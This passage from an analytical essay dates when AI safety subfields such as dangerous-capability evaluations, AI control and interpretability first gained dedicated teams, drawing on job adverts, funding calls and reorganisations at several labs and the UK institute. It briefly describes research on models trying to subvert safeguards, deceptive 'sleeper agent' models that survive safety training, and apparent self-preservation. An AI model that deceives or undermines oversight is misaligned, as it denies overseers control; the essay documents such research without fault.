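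Apollo had starter funding at launch and estimated a gap of $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records an award of $1,535,480 in June. This grant helped keep the team going, but it came after the launch and so cannot explain why the team formed.

Anthropic had a result from dangerous-capability testing before it had much of a team for it. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023) reports that over the previous six months Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get dangerous biological information out of its model. Spread evenly, 150 hours is about six hours a week. Anthropic's own staff must have spent more time than that building the tests and the secure interface, but the figure doesn't show that it had a full-time group. Anthropic wrote that it "is building up" a research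 team for the work and gave no leader or head count.

*Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2023), an advert preserved on the job board of the investor Menlo Ventures, is also dated 26 July. It uses the name "Frontier Red Team" and places the group inside Anthropic's policy team. Anthropic's later *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes the work as led by a former UK government official who "is launching a new research team". So 26 July is a sound date for the name and the decision to hire, but the team may have reached two full-time members before or after it.

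OpenAI instead announced a leader and a mandate before any results. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, to track catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, persuasion, biological weapons and models that replicate themselves. Das (2023), in *AI's DEFCON Team*, reported the announcement on 27 October, so it was made no later than that day. DIGIT, a technology news site, found two vacancies listed with the announcement.

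Vacancies alone would not show that the team had more than one member, but a colleague who advertised them in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* mentioned two early members besides Madry by first name. If they worked on it full time, Preparedness was a dedicated team at or soon after its announcement. Madry (2023) still called it "a new team I'm building" in *Preparedness @ OpenAI* on 9 December, which fits a small group that was growing.

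The British government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Those are the dates of political decisions, and a government can announce a body long before it recruits technical staff. Finished work is firmer evidence that staff were in place, but it gives a much later date. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a test that the British institute ran jointly with its American counterpart before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The British evaluators had surely started well before then.

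### Two funding calls

On 10 November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that Open Philanthropy would fund benchmarks for language-model agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $0.3 million and $3 million.

It is debatable whether this was a call for dangerous-capability evaluations. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn whether agents could replace people in common professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research. Only the second of these is plainly about harm, and one example of a suitably hard task was making a million dollars. On the other hand, the call cites Shevlane and colleagues on the shortage of tests for extreme risks, and it accepted projects like METR's task suite. It also separated ability from inclination, the distinction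 that defines the subfield. It excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how competent they were when they didn't refuse.

The 2023 call qualifies as a marker, but it was not devoted to the subfield. Open Philanthropy's later *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations says the 2023 call "did not focus solely" on capabilities relevant to global catastrophe. It adds that the British and American institutes had used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test models before release. Some of the grants paid for dangerous-capability evaluations, whether or not the applicants intended that.

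The later call required new benchmarks to have a link to catastrophic risk. Applicants could propose tests of cyberattack skills, AI research, adaptation to hostile environments or the ability to undermine human oversight. Tests of anything else needed a specific threat model. The call's page has no launch date, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy had closed applications by 14 April. The call therefore probably dates from early 2025, around the time of the funder's separate 21-topic call on technical safety research. By then ARC's evaluators had been at work for more than two years.

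### The evaluation dates side by side

| Role | Event | Date | Precision | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening event (if alignment tests count) | Barnes proposes measuring the alignment of current models | 20 November 2021 | Day | Forum post by Barnes |
| Opening event or marker: job advert | ARC seeks contractors to test whether models could seek power | 19 July 2022 | Day | Team lead's advert, Barnes |
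| Marker: named team and job advert | ARC's "evaluations project" advertises two staff posts | 9 September 2022 | Day | Employer's advert |
| Marker: workshop | One-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations | By February 2023 | Latest date only | Acknowledgements in Shevlane and colleagues |
| First public result | ARC's write-up of tests on GPT-4 and Claude | 17 March 2023 | Day | Team's own site, METR |
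| Opening event or marker: first paper to define the subfield | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | May 2023 | Month | Publication date |
| Marker: named team and job advert | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | 26 July 2023 | Day, for the advert | Employer's advert, on the site of Menlo Ventures |
| Marker: funding call (partly on the subfield) | Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks | 10 November 2023 | Day | Funder's post, by Cotra |
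| Organisation founded | ARC Evals becomes METR | 4 December 2023 | Day, for the announcement | Organisation's own site, METR |
| Marker: funding call (devoted to the subfield) | Open Philanthropy's call on capability evaluations | Early 2025, by 14 April | Interval | Funder's page, Open Philanthropy |
| Dedicated team | ARC's evaluations team | January to 9 September 2022 | Interval | Employer's advert and METR's later description |
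| Dedicated team (probable) | Apollo Research | By 29 May 2023 | Latest date only | Organisation's launch post, Apollo Research |
| Dedicated team (probable) | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Around 27 October 2023 | Approximate | News report by Das and a colleague's post |
| Dedicated team | UK AI Safety Institute's evaluators | By 22 October 2024 | Latest date only, probably much too late | Joint test report, NIST |

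## AI control, from first paper to advertised teams

AI control is the study of safeguards that work even when AI models are trying to undermine them. Its first paper is easier to agree on than that of interpretability or evaluations. The teams are harder to date, because one of the earliest was an existing nonprofit that changed its research focus, and another belongs to a government body that removes its old job adverts.

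### Why the count usually starts in December 2023

People were writing about how to confine a dangerous AI system, often under the name "boxing", long before 2023. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, seems to have had earlier work like this in mind when he introduced Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, and credited Redwood with "a bit of a renaissance" in control. Redwood makes a stronger claim, writing that it "introduced" the research area.

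Both descriptions can be right, because later researchers mostly build on Redwood's paper. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger released *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* as a preprint in December 2023 and later published it at ICML. It comes first in the reference list of *Out of Control* (2025), a paper that argues for bringing engineers' control theory into alignment research. The next four references are to work on control and related problems from October 2024 to January 2025. Counting from December 2023 therefore dates a group of researchers who share a name, a problem and a set of citations. Counting from the boxing literature would date a much older worry. (Anyone searching by title should know that Redwood's own blog calls the paper *Improving Risk Despite Intentional Subversion*.)

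The idea is a little older than the paper. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace it to the last 20 minutes of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who asked what they would do if they had to align AI systems right now. Shlegeris had been giving talks on that question for years, but after the meeting Greenblatt worked on it more or less full time, for two weeks and then for about two months. They noticed that nearly all the promising methods they could spell out would work by stopping or catching a misbehaving model, and they generalised from there. Neither gives a date for the meeting, but it took place earlier in the same year that Cotra announced Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks.

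### Redwood's change of focus

Redwood's founding date can't be used to date the first control team, because nobody there worked on control as a subject of its own in its early years. The organisation began its first big project, on adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail), in mid-2021 with about six staff. It then moved into mechanistic interpretability.

Only a range of dates can be given for the change. In about December 2022, during a week's break in a training course Redwood was running, Shlegeris grew steadily more sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. For much of the first half of 2023, Redwood's researchers looked for problems where access to a model's internals would work better than simpler methods. The control paper took an average of two or three people "four months or something", so work on it probably started around August 2023. If Greenblatt's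 two months of planning are counted, the start moves back to about June. By October or November, Shlegeris was drafting presentations of a whole safety plan that relied heavily on control.

Redwood therefore turned to control between December 2022 and December 2023, most likely in mid-2023. A narrower estimate would rely too heavily on a conversation recorded about two years later, in which the two speakers hedge most of their dates.

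Whether the result was a dedicated team is also debatable. Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote the paper, and control was apparently the main job of at least two of them. But the definition also requires positions meant to outlast the current paper, and these nearly ended with it. The plan was to publish, write some blog posts, dissolve Redwood and work on control inside AI companies. Greenblatt remembers that when staff asked about job security, they were told their jobs were not at all secure.

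Redwood survived, though its staff shrank to Shlegeris and Greenblatt before growing to 12. Greenblatt soon moved to a different topic, and for a while only Aryan Bhatt worked full time on the follow-up paper. Under a strict definition, the first dedicated team at Redwood could date from 2024 or even 2025. The second half of 2023 seems the better answer because Shlegeris and Greenblatt intended to keep working on control at whichever organization would employ them, but that date should be labelled "probable". No job advert marks the change because Redwood moved its existing staff onto the problem.

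### The UK institute's control team

The clearest dated record of the UK AI Security Institute advertising its Control team is *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a hiring notice the institute lists under 11 March 2025. In it, the institute called control "a nascent field" and invited research scientists and engineers to apply to the team. The institute therefore had a named team by that date, although the notice doesn't include the team's size.

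By 22 February 2025, a job board had stored a copy of an advert for a lead research scientist, under the heading *Control Team*. The successful applicant's team "will initially include 3-4 research scientists" and would work beside a separate "Control empirics team". The future tense suggests that at least one of the two teams was still forming. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Engineer- Control Team*, in a copy stored on 5 April, offered mentorship from the principal research engineer "on our team" and named ControlArena as the team's first project. Another of the institute's adverts from that spring offered a place in "a team of 11 researchers" reporting to Alan Cooney.

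The increase from four people to 11 within weeks probably reflects different ways of counting rather than growth. The smaller number covers the research scientists under one lead, while the larger may also include the empirics staff and perhaps unfilled posts. The adverts are evidence that by 5 April 2025 the institute had a control team with several members and a shared project. The AI Security Institute now gives Cooney's title as Head of Autonomous Systems & Control, so control may not have been the lead's only responsibility, but the definition doesn't require it to be.

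The earliest possible date is much less certain. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving recalls that the institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving joined as a research director in April 2024, and later split it into several teams. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) One of these teams apparently worked on control, and in January 2025 Irving, Shlegeris and others published a paper sketching a safety case based on control. Some control research was therefore under way at the institute before the surviving adverts appeared. The first two people could have made it their main job at any time between April 2024 and 5 April 2025, perhaps by moving from the Safety Case Team.

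### "Join early": what a job advert can date

The AI Security Institute was recruiting again in 2026. Its advert *Control Red Team*, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, promised applicants that they would "join early, with real ownership over the team's direction". The same advert explains that the team grew out of the institute's previous research into control evaluations and safety cases. *Sub Team Lead*, an advert for the team's head, lists some of that work, including a software library for control experiments. "Early" was therefore a fair description of the new team but not of control work at the institute, and employers have an obvious reason to make any post sound like a founding one. Dating the British government's first control staff from this advert alone would give autumn 2026, which is more than a year too late.

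The institute may have created the lead's post for the new group or may have been replacing someone who had left, and the advert would read much the same either way. Mistaking a replacement for a first hire dates a team too late, sometimes by years.

Job titles aren't a reliable guide either. The AI Security Institute seems to have advertised the same post as *Sub Team Lead Red team*, which a search for "control" in titles would miss. The same search would return two irrelevant posts from 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. In January 2024 it advertised for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead", whose team would test for dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication. Its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* advert has "Controls" in its full title, but the job was to test safeguards against human misuse.

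The AI Security Institute's generic advert, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, covers three sub-teams, and there may have been no vacancy in any particular one. Its date also changed with reposting, from 26 May 2026 on one job site to "Posted today, 16 Jun" on another. A repost makes an advert look newer than it is, so the advert must have first appeared on or before the posting date on any copy.

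The AI Security Institute lists only current vacancies on its careers page, and the 2025 adverts survive because commercial job boards copied them. The employer's name can sometimes help date an undated copy. According to a note added to Irving's earlier post, *Why I joined AISI*, the institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, so the advert for the team of 11, which uses that name, must have been written, or at least edited, after that day.

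Applicants to the Control Red Team could face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leadership. They then needed a criminal record check and basic security clearance before the institute could appoint them. Successful applicants may also not start immediately. Irving left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024, after spending the intervening months on family travel and personal projects.

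### Two conferences and a recollection

Redwood, FAR.AI and the UK institute held the first ControlConf in London on 27 and 28 March 2025. The second took place in Berkeley on 18 and 19 April 2026 and drew 200 people, according to *Berkeley ControlConf 2026* (2026). ControlConf is better evidence of its hosts' initiative than of outside recognition, because they didn't need conference chairs to accept it, as the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop do. The London date is also not independent of the institute's hiring, since the institute was recruiting for its control team that month.

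*Announcing ControlConf 2026*, the organisers' announcement of the second conference, dates the first to "Feb 2025", a month too early. The year is still right, but the error places the conference before the institute's hiring notice of 11 March, when it actually came after. Since the organisers got the month wrong after only about a year, recollections of this kind are not reliable enough to establish which of two nearby events came first.

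FAR.AI said in May 2026 that the UK institute and Anthropic had dedicated control teams a year earlier. This statement only has to be right about the year. The adverts confirm it for the institute, but the evidence for Anthropic is weaker. MATS's *Ethan Perez*, a profile on the site of a research mentoring programme, describes Perez as leading an Anthropic team that works on control, adversarial robustness and other areas, which doesn't show that anyone worked mainly on control. Fabien Roger, a co-author of the first control paper who left Redwood for Anthropic, gave a talk at the London conference about using control in production. Anthropic plausibly had a dedicated team by the spring of 2025, but the evidence for this is mostly FAR.AI's statement.

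FAR.AI was also arguing that control had come a long way in 12 months, which gave it some reason to make the field look small at the start of that period. Its list omits Redwood, its own co-host, so it can't have been complete. The list is decent evidence for the teams it names, but weak evidence that organizations missing from it, such as Redwood and Google DeepMind, had no team.

### The funding call of 2025

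Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research covered 21 topics and closed on 15 April 2025. Its launch date isn't listed, but it was open by 10 March, when Narayanan forwarded it. Control evaluations were one of eight topics that Open Philanthropy starred as favourites, a somewhat firmer sign of interest than a listing alone.

The call came too late to have led to the first teams. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on applications within about two months, and it set a higher bar for grants to start a new organisation or team. By the time such a grant could have paid salaries, the UK institute had its control team and Redwood had been working on control since 2023.

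### The control dates side by side

The table includes the 2026 advert because a search is likely to find it. The advert could mark only the start of the new group.

| Role | Event | Date | Precision | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening event | Redwood's researchers work out the idea of control | Probably mid-2023, by December 2023 | Approximate | Participants' recollections, Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
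| Opening event or marker: first paper | Redwood's control paper | December 2023 | Month | Preprint date, from the references in *Out of Control* |
| Marker: job advert | UK institute seeks a lead research scientist on control | By 22 February 2025 | Latest date only | Job board's copy, *Control Team* |
| Marker: funding call | Open Philanthropy lists control evaluations | By 10 March 2025 | Latest date only | Forwarded email, Narayanan |
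| Marker: named team | UK institute's Control team | By 11 March 2025 | Latest date only | Employer's hiring notice, AI Security Institute |
| Marker: workshop | First ControlConf, London | 27–28 March 2025 | Day | Host's event page, *London ControlConf 2025* |
| Later conference | Second ControlConf, Berkeley | 18–19 April 2026 | Day | Host's event page, *Berkeley ControlConf 2026* |
| Later job advert | UK institute's Control Red Team | By 30 September 2026 | Closing date | Employer's advert, AI Security Institute |
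| Dedicated team (probable) | Redwood Research | December 2022 to December 2023, probably from mid-2023 | Interval | Participants' recollections, Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| Dedicated team | UK institute's control team | April 2024 to 5 April 2025 | Interval | Recollection by Irving and a job board's copy of an advert |
| Dedicated team (unconfirmed) | Anthropic | By about May 2025 | Latest date only | Outsider's recollection, *ControlConf 2026* |

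## Teams that are launched, renamed, spread out or closed

Team names can mislead readers about when a subfield gained dedicated staff, even though employers put the names and dates on record. Managers at large AI companies frequently start, merge and split groups, often for reasons that have little to do with any one subfield. Anyone who relies on the names alone can date a team's start too late, or record a closure when a few people have merely changed managers.

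### Two launches at Anthropic

In January 2024 Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team of a lead and two members. Its job was to attack Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail. The team had just published its first large paper, *Sleeper Agents*, about language models trained to deceive that kept deceiving after safety training.

Few dedicated teams are as well documented in public as this one, which had three people, a lead and a mandate from the employer. January 2024 is still too late as a start date, because a project of that size takes months and at least some of the work must have been done in 2023. Recruitment had begun by August 2023, when *Model Organisms of Misalignment* set out an agenda for building models with known faults to study them. It asked readers who wanted to do this at Anthropic to apply for the company's research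 scientist or research engineer post and mention their interest. A search of job adverts for the team's name would miss that round of hiring.

A search for "model organisms team" would also fail, because Anthropic named the group after its task rather than its line of research. Strictly speaking, it isn't a named model organisms team, just as OpenAI's Clarity team wasn't a named interpretability team.

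In 2025 Anthropic introduced a Safeguards Research Team and listed all ten people in it, including the lead, Mrinank Sharma. The launch also followed finished work on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Few launches come with such a good head count, but it is weaker evidence for any single subfield than the three names of 2024, because the team was to cover robustness to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. Monitoring for misalignment is a large part of AI control, but Anthropic didn't say who would do it. The ten may have included a dedicated control team, or just one person who worked on control a day a week.

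### When the team is one person

Model welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. Kyle Fish joined Anthropic's existing alignment science team in mid-September 2024 to work on it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. 80,000 Hours later introduced Fish as the first person at any major AI company to work on the subject full time. Nobody else at Anthropic worked on it full time, though colleagues took an interest and one, Ethan Perez, had co-written several relevant papers.

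Fish was therefore one FTE inside a team with a different subject, which doesn't make a dedicated team. In 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, but one person can run a programme, so this doesn't show that it had a dedicated team. *Anthropic's model welfare announcement*, published the same day by a friend and former colleague of Fish's, named Fish as the company's model welfare researcher, in the singular.

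Outside writers referred to a model welfare "team" at Anthropic before there was public evidence that it had a second member. In September 2025 an Observer article, *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare*, reported that the company wanted another full-time employee for its "model welfare team". The blogger thezvi used the same phrase in *Fable and Mythos* in June 2026. Neither gave a head count. The 2025 vacancy may well have been for the second post, but a vacancy doesn't show when anyone started work. The earliest date for a dedicated team at Anthropic is therefore the programme's announcement in 2025, and there is no firm latest date.

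Lowering the threshold to one person would move the date back to September 2024. Raising it from two people to three would not change the date for the stress-testing team, which had three people when Anthropic announced it. In these cases the step from one person to two matters most, but it is also the least documented, because journalists write about first hires and companies announce launches, while hardly anyone announces that a second person has joined.

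The search also has to extend beyond the big companies. Earlier in 2024, Fish co-founded Eleos AI, a research organisation on AI sentience and wellbeing. If two people worked there full time from the start, model welfare had a dedicated team before Anthropic hired anyone to work on it.

### A team of 30, or of 50

Google DeepMind has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2016. By 2022 it had two subteams. Alignment ran many small projects, and Scalable Alignment ran a few larger ones meant to make the promising approaches work on the strongest models. By August 2024 the two had merged into an AGI Safety & Alignment team. This team had new subteams for subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, and its Frontier Safety group ran dangerous-capability evaluations. It belonged to a wider safety organisation, which also trained the then-current Gemini models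 to behave safely.

In 2024, when somebody asked how big the team was, one of its leads answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Even 50 left out the people working on present-day safety. The team had reported growth of 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024, using one boundary that the lead called specific but arbitrary. Together those figures mean that it had nearly doubled:

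1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

50 is 67% more than 30, and that difference is larger than the growth in either period. Someone who used the narrow boundary one year and the wide one the next would find rapid growth even if nobody had joined, and the opposite mistake would hide real growth. If the boundary stays fixed, the growth rate is probably sound, even though the head count is uncertain by 20 people.

For dating a subfield, how teams split into subteams matters more than how large they were. In 2022 interpretability was one project on a long list at the Alignment subteam, and by August 2024 it had its own subteam. Google DeepMind therefore most likely formed a dedicated interpretability team between those two dates, and using the 2016 founding date would put it at least six years too early. Even within subteams, most researchers in early 2025 still chose their own topics, provided they could find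 collaborators and persuade Rohin Shah, one of the leads, that the project was worthwhile, so a researcher could presumably leave a subfield without any change in the organisation chart.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their group did much of the frontier safety work two years earlier, and that this work is now done by "a huge number of teams across Google". Their group still assesses risks with many partner teams. More people at Google probably work on dangerous capabilities than in 2024, but the share of them in a group with that mandate has surely fallen. A count of named teams would show no growth, or even a decline.

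Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google and Meta had dispersed the members and work of safety and responsibility teams in earlier reorganisations. The companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the firm rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Whichever side is right, the number of named teams is a poor guide to the number of people working on safety after such a reorganisation.

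Google DeepMind took up AI control without a launch of that kind. Shah and Farquhar say that monitoring models for misbehaviour became a priority for experiments "a couple of years ago", which suggests about 2024. By July 2026, "Agent Control & Monitorability" was the first research area in their summary, and the team had published a control roadmap. They don't say how many people work in each area, so a good deal of control work may have been done there under a broader team name.

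### New priorities under an old name

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its methods but kept its name. In 2024 it focused on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. It tried them on a range of practical tasks, with mostly negative results. Shah and Farquhar write that the team then moved most of its effort elsewhere. Nanda still referred to "my team" when he presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

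The team's new work includes helping to put probes into Google's products to catch misuse, although probing is older than the name "mechanistic interpretability". The team has also taken up what it calls model forensics, which investigates whether suspicious behaviour came from malign intent. In one case, researchers traced apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. For a history of staffing, the team still seems to belong to the subfield because it works largely with model internals, though a stricter definition that accepts only research on causal mechanisms could exclude part of the team.

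Anthropic's interpretability team has kept its name but changed its aims. Anthropic (2023) described its May update as "developing ideas on the Anthropic interpretability team", and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) opened with the same words in June. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

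Neither change calls for a new start date or an end date. An end date would be needed if most of an interpretability team's members switched to, say, testing models purely from the outside, because it would no longer be an interpretability team, even if their employer still called it one.

### How long did Superalignment last?

OpenAI announced "a new team" on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

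The superalignment team included staff from OpenAI's "previous alignment team" and continued part of its work. Leike explained the connection later that month in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. In 2022 the alignment team had two parts. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mainly GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a big product, that work passed to many other teams, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people came to work on it. "Scalable alignment" dealt with problems that did not exist yet, which Leike said was "basically what the superalignment team does". The renamed group had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it might have 30 by the end of the year.

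Half of one team therefore spread out while the other half took a new name. OpenAI's first team for supervising superhuman systems dates from 2022 at the latest, not July 2023.

The team ended on or shortly before 17 May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that day that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team and was integrating its members into its other research. Sutskever and Leike had just left. According to Axios, OpenAI also said the change had begun "weeks ago", so the team may have stopped working as a unit in April, and its end date, like most of the start dates, is an interval.

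OpenAI said that John Schulman, a co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024), which cited a report in Wired. By late August Schulman had also left, Fortune (2024) reported, as had Collin Burns, who had led Superalignment's research on generalisation. Some of the work may have continued under other people, but few researchers are named in connection with it after that summer.

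Superalignment lasted a little over ten months under that name, out of a planned four years. A rule that a team must survive for a year would, strangely, exclude its 20 researchers, who were backed by a fifth of the company's secured computing power, but count two people who stayed together for 13 months. Superalignment would pass if the time it spent as "scalable alignment" were included, so the result depends on whether a renamed team counts as a new one.

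A minimum duration also doesn't work for recent teams. A group that started in the autumn of 2026 can't have lasted a year by December, and leaving it out would make the newest subfields look slower to staff up than they were. Requiring that posts be *meant* to outlast the current paper avoids this problem, since it concerns the plan at the start. Superalignment easily meets that requirement. Duration is still useful for judging whether a subfield kept its researchers. A one-year threshold is reasonable for that, as long as teams younger than a year count as undecided, not as failures.

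### Successors in name and disputed endings

On 25 September 2024 OpenAI announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Gizmodo, covering later departures in July 2026, described this team as seemingly the successor to Superalignment, but the shared word "alignment" is about the only evidence for that. Mission Alignment had a different lead and started four months after Superalignment ended. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that the team's task was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Treating the two teams as one would extend OpenAI's alignment team to 2026 by counting seven people who had a different job.

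It is harder to tell whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded it at the end of July 2026. A day later Constantin added OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times and OpenAI hardly disagree about the facts, but they disagree about whether the new arrangement is a closure. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that its research leaders for these subjects all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

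A team can be dedicated to a subfield whatever its name, and it would be surprising if OpenAI no longer had one for dangerous-capability work. It is unclear whether the *named* team ended in July 2026.

Plenty of other news that summer could be mistaken for team closures. In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, which doesn't mean that any team closed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report of a messy reorganisation among the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models, which may or may not have closed any of them.

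### A rule for keeping the record

These cases suggest four entries for each team:

1. Start: the date interval in which the second person began work on the terms of the definition. The announcement gets its own date and normally supplies only the end of the interval.
2. Names: each name, with the earliest and latest dates on which somebody used it, and whether that was the employer or an outsider.
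3. Predecessors: an earlier group counts as the same team if its lead or most of its members carried on with the same problem, and the start date then moves back. Otherwise it is a predecessor only if there is evidence that staff or tasks moved across. A similar name isn't enough.
4. End: the date interval in which the group ceased to meet the definition, with a note of where the people and the work went. If nobody knows whether a team still exists, the entry is the last date on which there is evidence of it.

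The fourth entry will often be the last date the team was known to exist. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which covers the whole Alignment team, had broad headings such as "Evaluation and oversight". These would be the same whether or not the 2024 stress-testing team still existed.

The table applies the rule to the teams in this section. "By" again marks a latest possible date.

| Team | Earlier form | Start of the dedicated team | Size on record | Later changes |
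|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Stress-Testing | Unnamed work, recruiting by August 2023 | By January 2024 | 3 at launch | No end on record |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Research | None on record | By its announcement in 2025, for safeguards as a whole | 10 at launch | No end on record |
| Anthropic, model welfare | Fish alone, from mid-September 2024 | After the 2025 programme announcement, if at all | 1 in 2025 | Outsiders write of a "team" from September 2025 |
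| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety & Alignment | AGI safety team from 2016, later Alignment and Scalable Alignment | 2016, for AGI safety as a whole | 30 to 50 in 2024 | Active in July 2026, with frontier safety work spread across Google |
| Google DeepMind, interpretability | One project among many in 2022 | Probably 2022 to August 2024 | Unknown | New priorities after 2024, same team |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | "Scalable alignment", half of the alignment team | By the end of 2022 | About 20 in July 2023 | Renamed by 5 July 2023, dissolved between about April and 17 May 2024 |
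| OpenAI, Preparedness | None on record | Around 27 October 2023 (probable) | At least 3 in its first months | End of the named team disputed, late July 2026 |

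## Head counts reconstructed after the fact

A yearly head count for each subfield would show when it passed two full-time researchers, or ten, without relying on team names, which are unreliable. However, the available counts can't date a first team. Some are later estimates projected back into the past, and the others come from a survey that began in 2023, when interpretability, evaluations and probably control already had dedicated teams. The survey can sometimes date later growth to within about a year.

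### Seventy organisations and 629 people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, each with a founding year, one category and an estimated number of FTEs. The estimates add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations that closed in 2024. The author used this list to chart the number of organisations and staff for every year from 2010 to 2025, in total and by category. Exponential curves fitted best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%.

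When a reader asked where the staff numbers came from, the author said they had looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". For the big companies, the author used research agendas and publications and tried to count only teams working full time on safety, which gave 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One commenter was surprised that the numbers were so small, and another thought Google DeepMind had more than 40. One of Google DeepMind's own leads considered 30 to 50 defensible in 2024. The author conceded that the method misses people who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. The corrected list includes it once, with 30.

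All of this is reasonable enough for a rough total in 2025. The earlier years are a problem because the author had no staff numbers for them.

### Two ways to fill in the missing years

The author assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a post from 2022, the same author had instead assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew in a straight line. For an organisation founded in year f with F people in 2025, the two models give these numbers for year t:

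constant model: N(t) = F

linear model: N(t) = 1 + (F − 1) × (t − f) / (2025 − f)

For an organisation founded in 2015 that has 10 FTEs in 2025, the constant model assumes ten people from the start, so the organisation passes a threshold of five in its first year. The linear model starts at one person, adds 0.9 a year and reaches five about four and a half years later, in 2019. With a threshold of two people, the dates are much closer, 2015 and early 2016. An analyst could therefore move the date on which this organisation became a five-person group by four years just by switching models.

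Apollo Research launched in 2023 with a published team of eight, so it can be used to check both models. The list gives Apollo 19 FTEs. For 2023, the constant model estimates all 19 and the linear model estimates one. The author knew that neither model suits every organisation, and pointed out in the comments that the linear model fails for those that grow quickly and then level off.

The constant model assumes that no organisation grows after its first year, so total staff can rise only when someone founds a new organisation. The staff series is therefore a count of foundings, weighted by how large each organisation later became, and the 21% growth rate describes that weighted count.

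### A safety group younger than its company

Both models are least accurate for a company that existed before its safety team. The constant model assigns 30 safety researchers to DeepMind from 2010, when the company was founded, but DeepMind's AGI safety team dates from 2016. When Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike had joined what Krakovna called "DeepMind's AI safety group", Krakovna had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which started in 2014.

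Switching to the linear model improves the head counts but hardly improves the date. The model puts about 13 people at DeepMind by 2016, with the second arriving during 2010, because the line still starts at the company's founding. Using it to date DeepMind's first dedicated team would give an answer that is off by about six years. Starting the line in the year the safety group formed would work better, but the analyst would already need to know that year, which is what the head count was supposed to reveal.

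An older count of the same company is more useful than either model. In 2022 the author first estimated that DeepMind had 5 safety researchers, then raised the estimate to 10 in an edit to the earlier post. If 10 was right for 2022 and 30 for 2025, the group passed 20 between those years. The interval is wide, but it is based on two estimates of actual staff.

### Why the past keeps getting larger

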